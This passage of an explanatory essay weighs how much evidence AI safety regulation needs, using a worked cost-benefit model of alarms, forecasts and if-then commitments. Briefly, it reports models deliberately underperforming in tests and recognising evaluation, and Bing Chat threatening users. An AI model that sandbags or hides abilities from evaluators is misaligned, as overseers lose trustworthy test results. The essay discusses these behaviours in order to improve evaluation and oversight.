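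Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. For example, after Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down a product's dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

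A run of successes can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues list those successes among the reasons engineers neglected warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a release. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge and their main burden is usually paperwork.

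They list 15 measures of this kind, including outside risk assessments, records of compute use and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute. They answer the objection that such rules lead to stricter ones later by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers.

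The two sides' stated positions are close. The 2024 statement sets its high standard only for highly committal policy, and its signatories also want transparency. Casper and colleagues are more worried about how politicians and companies use the slogan, and they compare that use to the tobacco industry's repeated calls for more research. They also point out that the statement didn't disclose that five of its 17 signatories had ties to AI companies. It should have, but the ties don't make its argument wrong.

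California's experience supports the worry about delay. The veto of SB 1047 blocked its reporting requirements along with its stricter rules, and the state did not adopt reporting requirements until SB 53, a year later.

In *AI Snake Oil*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper et al.). They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. Bengio and colleagues' examples of resilience include strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats.

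Resilience is useful under almost any forecast. A hospital that can restore its computers from backups is safer from human hackers as well as from AI. But a government with a limited budget must still choose between protecting hospitals and monitoring for new diseases, and that choice depends on an estimate of which threat is more likely. Resilience also can't help with a harm that society couldn't recover from.

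The expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto agrees that policy should rest on evidence, but it doesn't limit evidence to harm that has already happened. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also accept modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause enormous harm.

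Climate change is a better comparison for AI than nuclear chain reactions, because no theory explains what the next AI model will be able to do in the way that physics explains a chain reaction. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Outside experts could have checked the models long before most of the damage occurred.

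The California report advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. It recommends measures that would generate evidence, including disclosure, outside evaluation and reporting of harmful incidents. It doesn't specify how reliable a prediction must be to justify a more expensive measure. Bommasani was a lead writer of the report and also signed the 2024 statement. The two documents are consistent if a good forecast can meet the statement's high standard.

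### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a forecast has to provide. A government can adopt a safety measure now, or wait for an alarm, such as a failed test, and adopt it then. Costs and harms are in the same unit, such as billions of dollars.

- C = 10 is the cost of the measure.
- H = 1,000 is the size of the harm.
- r = 0.2 is the share of the harm that the measure averts.
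- p = 0.1 is the probability that the harm is coming.
- q is the chance that the alarm goes off in time if the harm is coming.
- f = 0.1 is the chance that the alarm goes off if no harm is coming.

If the government acts now, it pays 10 for certain and still faces a 10% chance of the remaining harm of 800, so its expected loss is 90. If it waits, its expected loss is 100.9 − 19q. A perfect alarm brings that down to 81.9, and an alarm that never detects the danger leaves it at 100.9. In general, acting now is better when

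p(1 − q)rH > C[1 − pq − (1 − p)f]

The left side is the extra harm the government can expect if it waits. If the harm is coming (probability p) and the alarm misses it (probability 1 − q), the government loses the benefit of the measure (rH). The right side is the expected saving from waiting. The government saves C only if no alarm sounds, because it still pays C after a true alarm (probability pq) or a false one (probability (1 − p)f). With the numbers above, acting now is better if q is below about 0.57.

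| Probability of harm (p) | Acting now is better if the alarm catches fewer than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% of real dangers |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 95% |

Halving the alarm's miss rate, 1 − q, has the same effect on the left side as halving the probability of harm, p, because the two are multiplied there. People who argue about AI policy mostly argue about p. Suppose p is 10% and the alarm catches half of real dangers, which makes acting now slightly better than waiting. Waiting becomes better if p falls to 5%, or if the miss rate falls from 50% to 25%. Two officials whose estimates of p differ by a factor of two could therefore still agree on a policy if the alarm were sufficiently good or bad.

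Nobody can check an estimated probability of AI catastrophe against a record of past ones, but testers can measure how often a warning test detects an ability they know a model has. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

The example assumes that a late response costs as much and achieves as much as an early one, which may be far from true because nobody can recall a model once people have copied its parameters. If the late measure averts only 10% of the harm, acting now is better even with a perfect alarm. But delay can also help, because officials may learn which measure works. If the late measure averts 30%, waiting is better if the alarm catches more than 38% of dangers.

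C must also include the risks that the measure itself creates, as Sunstein argued. Acting now can be expected to avert at most 20, so if C rises above 20, for instance because a rival state gains an advantage, the measure isn't worth adopting even without an alarm.

The calculation can also be used to value process regulation, such as reporting duties and outside audits. With an alarm that catches 50% of dangers, the government's best choice is to act now, at an expected loss of 90. If reporting duties and audits raise the detection rate to 90%, waiting becomes the better choice and the expected loss falls to 83.8. They would therefore be worth up to 6.2, more than half the cost of the measure, even if they never prevented any harm directly.

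### Which forecasts should count

A forecast can support a costly decision only if somebody registers it in advance, with a date and a probability. Otherwise, forecasters can choose the measure that fits after seeing the results. CSET made this complaint about the smooth metrics for emergent abilities.

Companies already make loose forecasts of dangerous abilities, and Bommasani and colleagues report some of them. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In May, before any harm had occurred, it added such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. But "substantial" could mean 20% or 80%, so nobody can score the forecast's accuracy. In April OpenAI said it expected its models to cross its high-risk threshold for biology "in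 the near future", but it gave no date. Outsiders could score the estimates that the EU's code of practice requires, if companies published them.

Forecasters should also be well calibrated, so that events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is the best available check on p. Forecasters' record on benchmarks is a reason to adjust the dates they predict for similar abilities, but it is little evidence of how accurate their estimates of catastrophe are.

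Forecasters can partly get around this by dividing a danger into steps, some of which can be checked soon. The biosecurity specialists surveyed in 2025 did this when they made their estimate of epidemic risk depend on AI's result on a virology test. Anyone can check whether AI has passed the test, but how much passing it raises the risk remains a matter of judgement.

Under the warning-time formula, the **lead time must exceed the response time**. In the worked example, an alarm counts towards q only if it goes off early enough, so one that detects every dangerous ability three months too late has a q of zero.

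The alarm also needs **known rates of missed and false alarms**. Even if an alarm has caught five out of five known dangers, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence, which is below the 57% needed to justify waiting in the example. Testers could build a longer record by trying their tests on older models whose abilities are now well understood. They could also train models to hide an ability, then give them to colleagues who don't know about the hidden ability to test. The second check matters because Bengio and colleagues report that some models have performed worse on purpose in experimental tests, and that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested.

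False alarms matter less in the formula. If the false alarm rate f rises from 0 to 50%, the detection rate q needed to justify waiting rises from 53% to 76%, because a government that waits will often pay for the measure anyway. But the formula leaves out how false alarms affect later decisions. Officials who have responded to several false alarms may ignore the next alarm, which lowers q.

Finally, the forecast should predict results on a **test tied to real harm**. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in use. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so even an accurate forecast of those scores would have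 missed the problem.

A test gives better evidence about real harm if it resembles what an attacker would do. Testers can have a model attack a realistic copy of a company's network, or compare how novices perform a laboratory task with and without AI. The second test also measures marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds to what people could already do. Tests like these are expensive, so forecasters will probably have to predict their results from cheaper tests and occasionally run the expensive ones to check the predictions.

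### Matching the evidence to the cost

Few forecasts of dangerous abilities come near these standards today. Acting can still be justified, because measures that impose little burden need much less evidence. For the weak version of the principle, Sunstein suggests a scale: weak evidence of harm justifies more research, somewhat stronger evidence justifies telling the public, and still stronger evidence justifies controls. The table adapts this scale to AI.

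| Measure | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Registering models, disclosing test results, reporting incidents | A plausible route to serious harm |
| Compulsory tests and outside audits | A measured trend towards a dangerous ability, or signs that companies' own tests miss things |
| Safeguards or limits on release | A warning test that goes off, or one that can't rule the ability out |
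| Waiting periods and other forms of pacing | Evidence that dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than institutions can respond |
| A pause on training | Calibrated forecasts of severe harm, alarms too late or unreliable to wait for, and a plan for using the time |

In the worked example, a measure is worth adopting without any alarm if p is greater than C/(rH), which is 5% for the measure that costs 10. This threshold rises in proportion to cost, so a measure that averted as much harm would need a probability of only 0.5% if it cost 1, but 50% if it cost 100. A pause would cost far more than a reporting duty but might also avert more of the harm, so its supporters have to estimate both its cost and the harm it would avert.

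Supporters of a pause also have to show both that severe harm is fairly likely, which takes good forecasts, and that waiting for a warning is unsafe, which is most plausible when forecasts are poor. Evidence for both is hard to obtain together, but the two claims are compatible. Forecasters might be right that a dangerous ability will probably arrive within two years but unable to say which model will have it. Arguing only that nobody can predict anything gives no reason to think that severe harm is likely.

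How much evidence a measure needs also depends on how easily a government can undo it. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench rules that don't work. A rule that expires after a year unless lawmakers renew it is less of a commitment, so it can reasonably rest on weaker evidence. This argument applies less to a pause, because a rival will keep the gains it makes during the pause.

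### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a way to act on a forecast without taking on the full burden at once. A company or government names a dangerous ability and decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have it. For example, a company might commit to restricting access to a model and protecting its parameters from theft if the model can give a novice significant help with a biological weapon. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, calls this approach "evidence-based" because the restrictions don't apply until tests show that a model has the ability.

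Many developers have adopted the idea. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such commitments are central to these documents. Some frameworks require the company to stop development in certain cases. Meta's requires it to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" level of risk, and OpenAI's requires it to halt further development until specified safeguards are in place.

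An if-then commitment shortens the response time, because people have already agreed on what to do and may have prepared the safeguards. It also lets people who disagree about p agree on a rule, since someone who thinks the ability is decades away should expect the commitment to impose very little burden.

But an if-then commitment does not improve the alarm. In the worked example, a government with such a commitment is still waiting, and it would do better to act now if its alarm catches only half of real dangers. A company may still discover the ability late. It also usually judges its own results, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic showed how much room for judgement those results can leave. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks rarely set explicit numerical limits on risk, and that outsiders have seldom checked whether companies follow the frameworks.

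Developers usually commit to starting safeguards when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. They can miss fewer dangers by starting safeguards unless tests show that the model lacks the ability. Several companies, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, applied this stricter standard in 2025 when their test results were unclear.

The stricter standard produces more false alarms but can still be worthwhile. If it raises the share of dangers caught from 50% to 95%, and the rate of false alarms from 10% to 50%, the expected loss from waiting in the worked example falls from 91.4 to 86.5, below the 90 from acting at once. The stricter standard works well there because the loss from responding to an alarm is only 10. If each alarm stopped a company's training for a year, false alarms would cause much larger losses, and the company would have a strong reason to decide that its results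 were clear.
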